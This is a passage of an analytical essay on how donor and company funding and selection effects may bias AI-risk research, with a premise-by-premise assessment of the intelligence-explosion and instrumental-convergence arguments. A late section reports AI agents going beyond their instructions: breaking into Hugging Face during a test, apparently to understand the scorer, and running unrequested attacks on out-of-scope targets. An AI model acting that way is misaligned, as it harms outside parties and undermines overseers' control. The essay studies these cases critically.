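The money makes the funded researcher's results a larger share of what her colleagues see, and it leads more newcomers to learn her method. Suppose the twenty researchers run 75 experiments each on average, and she runs 80. She has about a 5 percent chance of training the next newcomer, which rises to about 11 percent if the company pays for her to run another 100. In the simulations, company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger grants made it less likely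 still. The company could select whom to fund by method only because the researchers started with different methods.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supported anyone who ran more than 75 experiments. This made things worse, because a researcher who ran 60 on her own and 20 for the company now qualified for public money too, while an unsponsored colleague who ran 70 got nothing. The public funder helped only when it ignored the experiments the company had paid for.

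In AI risk, the closest thing to a method is a way of judging arguments about machines that don't exist yet. Some researchers trust reasoning about idealized agents, and others trust only experiments on real systems. A donor who prefers the first group can enlarge it by funding it, without changing anyone's mind. If a government later looks for experienced AI safety researchers, many of those it finds will be people the donor supported, as happened to the public funder in the simulation.

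Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes something similar on a smaller scale. Many safety researchers have recently taken up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls this surge misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked that their colleagues had joined in because "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Unlike in the case of the heart drugs, nobody yet knows whether this research is a mistake.

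### Choosing which results people hear

In 1954 the American tobacco companies set up a committee to fund research on smoking and health. It sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized the studies most favourable to smoking. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) ask how much damage someone could do this way even if every study were honest.

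Their scientists also compare two treatments, but in this model B is better. Suppose B works 55 percent of the time and A 50 percent. Policy makers run no tests. They start out doubtful about B, listen to some of the scientists, and correctly revise their beliefs based on what they hear. A propagandist reads every scientist's results and passes on to the policy makers only those in which B did badly.

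If each study has ten patients, B will help fewer than five of them in about 26 percent of studies, just by chance. With 20 scientists testing it, the propagandist therefore has about five genuine but misleading studies to share each round. In many of the simulations, the scientists all became nearly certain that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. With 1,000 patients in each study, fewer than one study in a thousand would be misleading, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share.

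Policy makers were better informed when they listened to more scientists. But if they kept listening to the same number, adding scientists to the field often left policy makers worse informed, because the propagandist then had more studies to choose from.

Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and publish only the convenient ones. This worked best with tiny studies. A thousand studies with one patient each would produce about 450 in which B failed, and the propagandist could publish just those, whereas one study with a thousand patients would probably show that B was better. Sharing other people's research was often more effective than producing it, and it cost less and was harder to detect. A journalist with no agenda who reported one result for each side in every round also did some harm, because the policy makers approached the truth much more slowly than if they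 had seen every result.

Arguments are not random draws from a population, and repeating a fallacy does not make it valid. But a hard question usually has good points on both sides, and someone who hears only one side's points can become far too confident even if all of them are good. Suppose a reader learns that the pi program would have a reason to stay switched on, but not that an ordinary chess program never considers whether it might be unplugged. She has not accepted a bad inference, but she doesn't know how much weight to give it.

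A funder can also benefit from research that is true and important. The tobacco companies' committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies liked his work because it drew attention to a cause other than cigarettes. Critics describe much the same effect when they say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They may be right about why a company would pay for research on extinction, but the research could still be as sound as Hueper's.

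### What sponsorship does to drug trials

These models show what could happen, but not how often it does. The best source of measurements is probably Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. In the review's pooled results, a risk ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in the company-sponsored studies.

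| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

The first row implies that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rates the evidence for that row as moderate in quality and for the second as low. The interval for harms is too wide to support any conclusion. The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), so a reader who only checked whether each trial followed good procedure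 would have missed the problem.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs under different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies simply test better drugs. Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of the difference came from leaving unfavourable trials unpublished, and the difference shrank after medical journals began in 2005 to require researchers to register trials in advance.

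The pattern persists in recent clinical trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results that favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials that companies funded alone, and in 85 of 106 that they funded with others. By contrast, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal research, found that studies without industry sponsorship reported larger drug effects, although the sponsored studies more often drew favourable conclusions.

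The general mechanism probably applies to philosophical arguments too, because a donor can pick people and publicize their work in any field. The figure of 1.27 does not apply, because researchers needed hundreds of similar studies with clear outcomes, and a comparison group with other sponsors, to calculate it. Nobody has comparable data for papers on the orthogonality thesis.

Drug companies also have much more control over the research they fund than most donors do. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) reports that about 70 to 75 percent of what they spend on trials goes to contractors rather than to independent researchers. The companies and their contractors usually design the trial, analyse the data and draft the article. Thiel, by contrast, donated to MIRI but could not stop it from adopting views he despised.

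If a company hides a trial, outsiders can't work out what it found. A reader of Bostrom's paper has the whole argument and can look for a bad step without knowing who paid his salary. She is more likely to miss objections that no one had the time to write, because she would have to think of them herself.

### How much is an endorsement worth?

Most readers can't examine every argument, so they judge an argument partly by how many informed people accept it. Funding does the most damage through this reliance on others' judgment, as a simple calculation shows.

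Suppose an independent researcher who studies an argument has a 0.6 probability of endorsing it if it is sound and a 0.3 probability if it is unsound. A reader starts with a 0.5 probability that the argument is sound, or odds of 1 to 1. Each independent endorsement doubles the odds, because 0.6 is twice 0.3. After three endorsements the odds are 8 to 1, so her probability is 8/9, or about 0.89.

An institute then announces that its ten staff also endorse the argument. If the institute hires only people who endorse it, all ten would have done so whether or not the argument was sound. Their endorsements have a likelihood ratio of 1, so her probability should stay at 0.89. If she mistook the staff for ten more independent researchers, she would multiply her odds by 1,024 and become almost certain. The institute's money would then have distorted her opinion without making the argument any worse.

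Few employers are so strict. If each of the ten staff would endorse a sound argument with probability 0.95 and an unsound one with probability 0.9, their endorsements together would multiply her odds that the argument is sound by about 1.7, which is less than a single independent endorsement would.

A defender can reply that staff may have accepted the arguments before they were hired. Nate Soares, for example, was still working at Google when he attended his MIRI workshop. If the arguments persuaded him before anyone offered him a job, that counts as evidence, even if his opinion as an employee adds nothing to it. An institute that hires only people who already believe the arguments can't hire ten unless at least ten such people exist.

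This is a good reply, but it helps only a reader who knows how many people considered the argument. The table uses the same probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3, for a case in which the institute found ten people who agreed and everyone else in the pool disagreed.

| People who considered the argument | Share who agreed | Likelihood ratio | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67% | 62 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 50% | 3.8 | 0.79 |
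| 25 | 40% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 33% | 0.014 | 0.01 |

The same ten employees can therefore be strong evidence for the argument or against it. The numbers are this extreme partly because the example treats everyone's judgment as independent, which is not true of people who read the same forum. Correcting for this would weaken the evidence but not change which side it supports. An outsider would learn more from a record of how many people attended MIRI's workshops, and how many changed their minds there, than from its payroll.

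The size of the pool is hard to measure because people who aren't convinced tend to leave without saying so. The LessWrong post *But have they engaged with the arguments* explains how this can make those who stay feel too secure. If an argument has five steps and each loses a fifth of the people still reading, about a third of the original readers reach the end. Whichever step someone rejected, those remaining readers can correctly say that 80 percent of the people who considered it accepted it, even though two thirds of the original readers rejected the argument.

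### Is the AI risk community selected in this way?

In 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote about why high estimates of the risk made him uneasy. He thinks selection has affected both the people and the arguments. People who find the case convincing join the groups that discuss it, and those groups then put more work into finding and spreading arguments for the danger than against it.

A forum comment, *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, raises a similar worry and applies it to the classic arguments for orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The commenter says these arguments are qualitative, and a group that relies on qualitative arguments has fewer chances to find out it is wrong. A group of cardiologists who all believe in a drug may still run a trial that proves them wrong, as happened in 1989.

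In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased algorithms. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. They then classified the researchers by the vocabulary of their papers, and looked at who had written together among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

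About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same community. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a community rose to about 91 percent.

About half of the authors studied had used both vocabularies, so many don't belong neatly to either side. The study left out preprints, and Transformer reports that some safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, so the study probably missed many of the people critics have in mind. It did not cover funding, and it can't show which community is right.

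The study does show that researchers in both communities collaborate mostly within their own group. By its measure, such collaborations made up 74 percent of the total for safety researchers and 68 percent for ethics researchers. A reader who discounts safety researchers' fear of extinction because they mostly work with each other should also discount ethics researchers' lack of that fear.

Agreement within a small community would matter less if outsiders regularly checked its work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. Even that would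 be low for a field that wants governments to act on its findings.

### Asking people whom the donors didn't choose

One way around the problem is to survey AI researchers in general. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, whatever they thought about the risk, and 2,778 took part. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, at 5 percent.

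Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the movement. Some researchers suspect that the money influenced the framing of the survey's questions about existential risk. Grace replies that it's important to know whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question, though other dangers shouldn't be ignored.

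The critics could be right about the framing, since a funder who cannot pick the respondents can still influence what they are asked. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. But this selection is much weaker than hiring, and worried people may instead have been less willing to reply if they were tired of surveys. The result is decent evidence against the claim that only people on donors' payrolls take extinction seriously. It also counts against the view that extinction is likely, because the typical respondent put the chance at 5 percent. It is little help in judging the three arguments, since a person can answer 5 percent without having read any of them.

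The other outside evidence is that some famous scientists changed their minds. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) names Geoffrey Hinton among those who now call for robust safeguards against catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio has also become prominent in warning about it. Neither man owed his career to MIRI's donors. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, so if money had influenced him, it should have made him less worried.

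The weight of two such converts' endorsements again depends on the pool they are drawn from. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of extinction are overblown. If each of the three judged independently, with the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 used above, two endorsements and one refusal would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.70. But there's no special reason to choose those three, except that they are well known. Someone who counted every professor of machine learning would get a different answer, and would have to find out which of them had thought about the question.

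The converts may not have been independent of the community either. If Gebru is right that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Tegmark, he heard the case from a member of that community. His judgment would still have some value, since Tegmark could not have hired him to agree, but treating the two of them as separate discoverers of the danger would be double counting.

It also matters what they changed their minds about. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He is as qualified as anyone to judge how fast the technology is moving, but his testimony is much weaker evidence for a philosophical claim about which goals such a machine could have.

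### The money on the other side

Companies that sell AI have a reason to play down its dangers, and they have far more money than the donors. According to Transformer, the computing needed to train one leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That is more than ten times what Open Philanthropy has given MIRI since 2016.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's review process worked much like the studies run by Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist. Even if the researchers were completely honest, outsiders would still have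 seen a biased sample of their work.

Both accounts are anonymous, and they appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving has an interest in showing that companies hide the risks. However, the same article criticizes the small circle of donors and researchers that includes its funder, and discloses the connection, so Transformer doesn't seem to be simply repeating its funder's views.

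Companies can benefit from talking about danger too. According to Transformer, their leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then say that they should be the ones to build it, before somebody less careful does. A company's public statements are therefore poor evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. A finding that hurts the company's own product is better evidence, because the company had a reason to withhold it.

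There is no reason to expect the companies' money and the donors' money to cancel out, because the companies mainly influence what people learn about existing products, while the donors mainly influence how much people hear about machines that nobody has built. A reader could end up worrying too little about the products and too much about the machines.

The most neglected arguments may be those that neither side wants to fund. Swoboda and colleagues write that doubts about existential risk from AI have had plenty of media coverage but little rigorous treatment. Funding could partly explain this. A donor who thinks the danger is real will usually pay people to reduce it, and a company that wants to reassure its customers has little use for a careful philosophical paper. But sceptics also have less reason to write one, because somebody who finds the case for AI risk weak after ten pages will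 probably go back to her own research, while somebody who finds it convincing may spend 20 years on it.

Sceptics have had some support. Swoboda's co-authors include members of ordinary university philosophy departments, and Hanson made his case against a sudden intelligence explosion on a blog that Bostrom's institute sponsored. So a lack of money can't fully explain why the sceptical literature is thin, and some objections may be missing because they don't work. This is hard to check because there is no public registry of objections that philosophers thought of but never had time to write up, as there is for drug trials.

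## How do two of the arguments look when judged premise by premise?

People close to the AI risk community paid for some of the best sceptical work on its arguments. Thorstad disputed the intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism. Gallow drafted *Instrumental Divergence*, which disputes instrumental convergence, as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety. Both philosophers identify the premises they doubt and explain why, without relying on where the arguments came from.

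A premise can rest on inference, observation or someone's word, and the history of the argument matters mainly in the last case.

### The intelligence explosion

Good moved from the claim that a machine could design better machines to the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That takes more premises than he stated:

1. People will build a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
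2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
4. As machines improve, their ability to find further improvements will grow faster than the difficulty of finding them.
5. Nothing else that the work requires, such as chips, energy, data or experiments, will hold it back for long.
6. So machine intelligence will quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

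The steps about design are inferences that anyone can check, so it doesn't matter that Good worked for the British government or that IBM sponsored his lecture. The premise that people will build such a machine is a forecast based partly on observed progress and partly on expert judgment, so readers have some reason to ask who the experts are. The premises about difficulty and bottlenecks are claims about how research works that observation could support or undermine. Good had almost no observations to offer in 1965, so anyone who accepted those premises then was relying on his word.

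Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence and concentrates on growth, beginning with how much the argument needs. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising until the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence has risen a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad points to a famous 1960 model of hyperbolic population growth, which projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Demographers now expect the world's population to level off at about 11 billion.

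He then gives reasons to expect machine intelligence to level off too. Research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them, so machines would slow down as well. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Physical limits matter too, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

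Thorstad also finds little support for rapid growth in the work of its defenders. David Chalmers argued that a small difference in design ability can lead to a large difference in results, citing Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. That is one example from the very beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. Bostrom suggested that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But by 2014 each doubling of chip density took about 18 times as much research as it had in 1971.

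One reply is that chips kept improving for those four decades because companies kept adding researchers and money. If AI systems can do research, better systems amount to more researchers, and a company can copy software much faster than it can train engineers. Thorstad acknowledges that his point concerns what a *fixed* amount of research produces. It doesn't establish whether the supply of research would grow faster than the difficulty of making further progress.

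Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, answers the hardware objection by arguing that software progress alone could plausibly accelerate even if the supply of chips stayed the same. Eth and Davidson accept that slow experiments would be a bottleneck, but better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need in the past and might keep doing so. This shows that a bottleneck need not be permanent. Thorstad, however, thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence that it is likely, not just an account of how it could happen.

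One of his objections has held up less well. He noted that while the computing power behind chess programs and weather forecasts grew exponentially, their performance improved at best linearly, and he invited his opponents to find a measure that showed otherwise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has one. It estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. But on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best score has risen by a roughly steady 14 points a year. The same models can therefore appear to improve exponentially or linearly, depending on the measure. Neither measure shows how much better a system has become at designing its successor, which is what the argument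 depends on.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure this directly. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no extra people or chips. In their simplest usable version, the answer depends on three links:

- how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort increases, allowing for ideas getting harder to find;
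- how much research effort increases when AI systems become more capable;
- how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms become more efficient.

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the loop. Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI systems 0.5 percent more capable, each 1 percent of capability adds 1 percent to research effort, and each 1 percent of effort eventually makes algorithms 1.5 percent more efficient. The product is 0.75, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last and progress tapers off. If each 1 percent of capability added 2 percent to research effort instead of 1, the product would be 1.5, and each round would be larger than the last. A product of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth.

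This makes the missing premise in Good's argument precise. A company could automate all of its AI research and still see no intelligence explosion if the product stayed below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if one more point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough figure since the arrival of AI coding agents is about 9 percent, which is still too low. But they say the figure has been rising and that they can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

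METR, where Cunningham works, helped to pay for the study, and Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, hosted it. The study still found evidence that an explosion isn't under way, which would be surprising if location and funding determined conclusions. But that doesn't make the 9 percent figure more trustworthy. It is a rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it depends partly on the engineers' own accounts.

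Their models also allow for an acceleration that stays narrow or soon stops. AI systems might become extremely good at tasks with results that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at anything else. Progress might also hit the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. If training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other stage. For a while, the falling cost would look like the start of an explosion.

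### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper on what governments should do about a possible intelligence explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes the paper, which defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. That is a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks, that machines would surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. He concedes that diminishing returns may not prevent research from getting "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A spurt that squeezed five years of progress into six months and then stopped would fit the paper's definition and could be dangerous, but it would not show that Good was right.

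Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Part of the case is the inference that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can run many copies of a program at once. Readers can check this inference themselves, though the number of copies depends on the supply of chips. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the authors accept that limited hardware, work that resists automation or diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion.

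The evidence that automation is already happening comes largely from AI companies. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see AI's growing role in research as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see AI as another useful tool, like a spreadsheet or a modern programming language. The rise in Anthropic's figure from 1 to 26 percent in five months is unusual for an ordinary tool. But the figure measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of research. If AI systems did a quarter of the tasks and these were mostly the easy ones, research might speed up only a little.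 So even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, we can't tell from it whether Cunningham's product is above 1.

InfoCom also repeated the number to Greek readers, and 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, repeated it to Korean ones. Someone who read the paper and both reports would have seen the figure three times, on the apparent authority of 22 scientists, but it is still one company's measurement of itself. The authors include Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both signed in a personal capacity, so their employers don't necessarily agree with them, but they still have a financial interest in those employers.

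Researchers' expectations do seem to vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. This resembles the split between Oxford and Harvard over analytic sentences, except that company researchers may have seen results that the academics haven't. Working at a company could therefore inform their views as well as bias them, and an outsider can't tell how much it does of each without seeing the results.

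### Instrumental convergence

The second argument needs no explosion until near the end:

1. An advanced AI system will have goals and will choose whatever it expects to serve them best.
2. Its goals may well leave out human welfare.
3. Whatever its goals are, it could achieve them better if it stayed in existence, kept the same goals, became more capable and had more resources.
4. So it will probably pursue these things.
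5. Pursuing them will bring it into conflict with people, and it will be powerful enough to win.
6. So the likely result is a catastrophe.

The claim that such a system will have goals is a prediction about what engineers will build, so what people observe in real systems is evidence for or against it, and the companies have observed the most. The premise about human welfare combines an inference, the orthogonality thesis, with a guess about how well training works. The next two steps are inferences that don't depend on Omohundro's company or Bostrom's institute. The premise about conflict is a forecast, and people who expect an intelligence explosion will find it much easier to believe.

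Gallow first objects that premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. Having a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. If an AI system's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve itself would make you wait longer.

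A defender might answer that a superintelligence could get rich with hardly any effort. Gallow replies that a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, so assuming the downsides are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. We aren't entitled to that assumption if the orthogonality thesis is true.

His main case doesn't depend on this objection, because he goes on to test premise 4 directly with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by giving a random score to every way the world could turn out. She always chooses the option with the highest expected score. If you offer her two options, her random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one brings her more resources. With more options or a series of choices, three biases appear.

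- **Sia tends to leave less to chance.** An option with many possible outcomes averages the ones she likes with the ones she doesn't, so it seldom comes out on top.
- **She tends to keep her options open.** Suppose she sees five prizes in a row and can take one or wait for the next. She will take the first only if she likes it more than all the others, and the chance of that is one in five.
- **She tends to keep her present desires.** Suppose she can choose freely between *a* and *b* now, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose *a*. She has three possible outcomes, and two of them involve keeping her desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that she keeps them is two in three.

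Only Sia's preference for keeping her desires is on Bostrom's list. Gallow shows that her preference for keeping options open, which sounds like self-preservation, can lead her to risk her life. If she must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that leads to further choices if she survives, she will probably choose the roulette. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it at best weakly supports the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

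This is a serious problem for anyone who says that nearly *any* goal would make a machine dangerous, but less so for someone who starts with the goals people are likely to give machines. In Gallow's model, we can't infer from Sia's love of a world with a million paperclips whether she would like a world with a million and one. Real assignments are rarely like that. A system meant to make money or cure diseases would usually do better with more money or more laboratories, so its goals would favour resources much more often than random goals do. But a defender who makes this reply has to say which goals training produces, and can't work that out by reasoning alone. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training would make some desires more likely than others, and he ends by calling for empirical work on the desires that AI systems will have, if they have any.

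In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also separates what would help an agent from what it is likely to pursue. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts don't supply what the argument requires.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to goal preservation, the item Gallow found most plausible. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. But once it drops the goal, it no longer has that goal to fail at, so they see no point at which instrumental reason requires it to keep the goal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper replied that the systems people build will probably judge the future by their own present values, because humans roughly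 do this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. Both can be right, since the paper is about rationality and the commenter is predicting what engineers will make.

On the premise about conflict, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to wipe out everyone else. States, for example, seek power but don't usually destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live in rival states.

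The fellowship that supported Gallow doesn't affect whether his proofs are correct. It is some evidence that safety organizations also fund people who disagree with them, though one fellow is a small sample.

### What the agents of 2026 did

Omohundro and Bostrom had no advanced AI agents to observe. By 2026 such agents existed, and they sometimes went well beyond their instructions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, after switching off its safeguards against cyber misuse. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model carried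 out an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model.

These reports are evidence against the claim that an AI system will never do more than people ask of it. Under instrumental convergence, a system will seek resources or protect itself because doing so serves some further goal, so the reports confirm the argument only if the agents acted for that reason.

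METR's account matches part of that prediction. METR says the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, which would obviously be useful to an agent that wants a high score. If METR is right, the agents broke into another company as a means to an end. But that end was apparently a test score, and wanting to know how a scorer works is not the same as wanting to survive or to gather resources for any purpose. The agents could also have been repeating a habit, without weighing up what would serve their goals, if training had rewarded similar shortcuts before. It helps that METR looked at the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, but a model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its actions.

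The institute's percentages are even weaker evidence of motive, because they count actions. The newer model misbehaved more often, but the two models differ in many ways besides capability. The newer model still did not attack in about 71 percent of runs. Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely" applies here too.

The reports show similar behaviour, and the Hugging Face case includes some evidence of reasoning from ends to means. But they don't show a general drive towards power or self-preservation. Testers could look for such a drive by giving the same system many unrelated goals and recording whether it sought the same things each time.

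### Who can check the companies?

Outsiders have at least begun to examine the evidence on instrumental convergence, but most of the important measurements on the intelligence explosion exist only inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would need.

| Quantity | What outsiders have | What the companies could add |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in algorithms | Estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on scale and method | Computing used to train models since 2024 |
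| Human researchers | Total staff at leading companies grew about 2 to 3 times a year | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Computing for experiments | An estimate that it took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | Spending on it, by subject and over time |
| Computing for AI systems that do research | Nothing | Spending on it over time |
| AI's contribution to research | Engineers' reports and companies' own figures | The share of technical advances that AI produced |

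The gaps are large enough to matter, because the return to research is one of the three links in the loop. For a given growth in research effort, a tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms implies about twice the return that a threefold improvement does.

A high level of automation may impress investors and support a call for regulation, while a low one may reassure regulators. An outsider therefore can't simply assume that every number is too high. The definitions also leave room for honest error, because somebody had to decide what counts as "high-level supervision", and Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's 26 percent can't be compared with OpenAI's tasks that take days, because the two companies measured different things.

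The September paper proposes that governments put auditors inside the leading companies, and that companies report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they divide their research spending and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. An auditor could draw a random sample of the work that Anthropic counted and ask independent researchers to rate it again. An auditor could also check the company's spending records against its computing bills, which would be harder to misjudge than the degree of supervision.

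Outsiders could do some of this without special access, by testing whether released models can carry out new research. But 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will learn less and less about those systems from public tests. Even auditors with full access may struggle to keep up. Dawn Song, a co-author of the September paper who works at Meta, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people now need AI to monitor what AI agents do. An auditor who used the company's own model for this would again have to trust the company.

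Who chooses the auditors also matters, because a company could favour people whose methods produced convenient numbers, as happened with the heart drugs. A government that relied on experienced AI safety researchers, many of them funded by the same few donors, could add economists who have measured falling research productivity in drugs or semiconductors. These economists would know how to distinguish an acceleration from a mere increase in spending.
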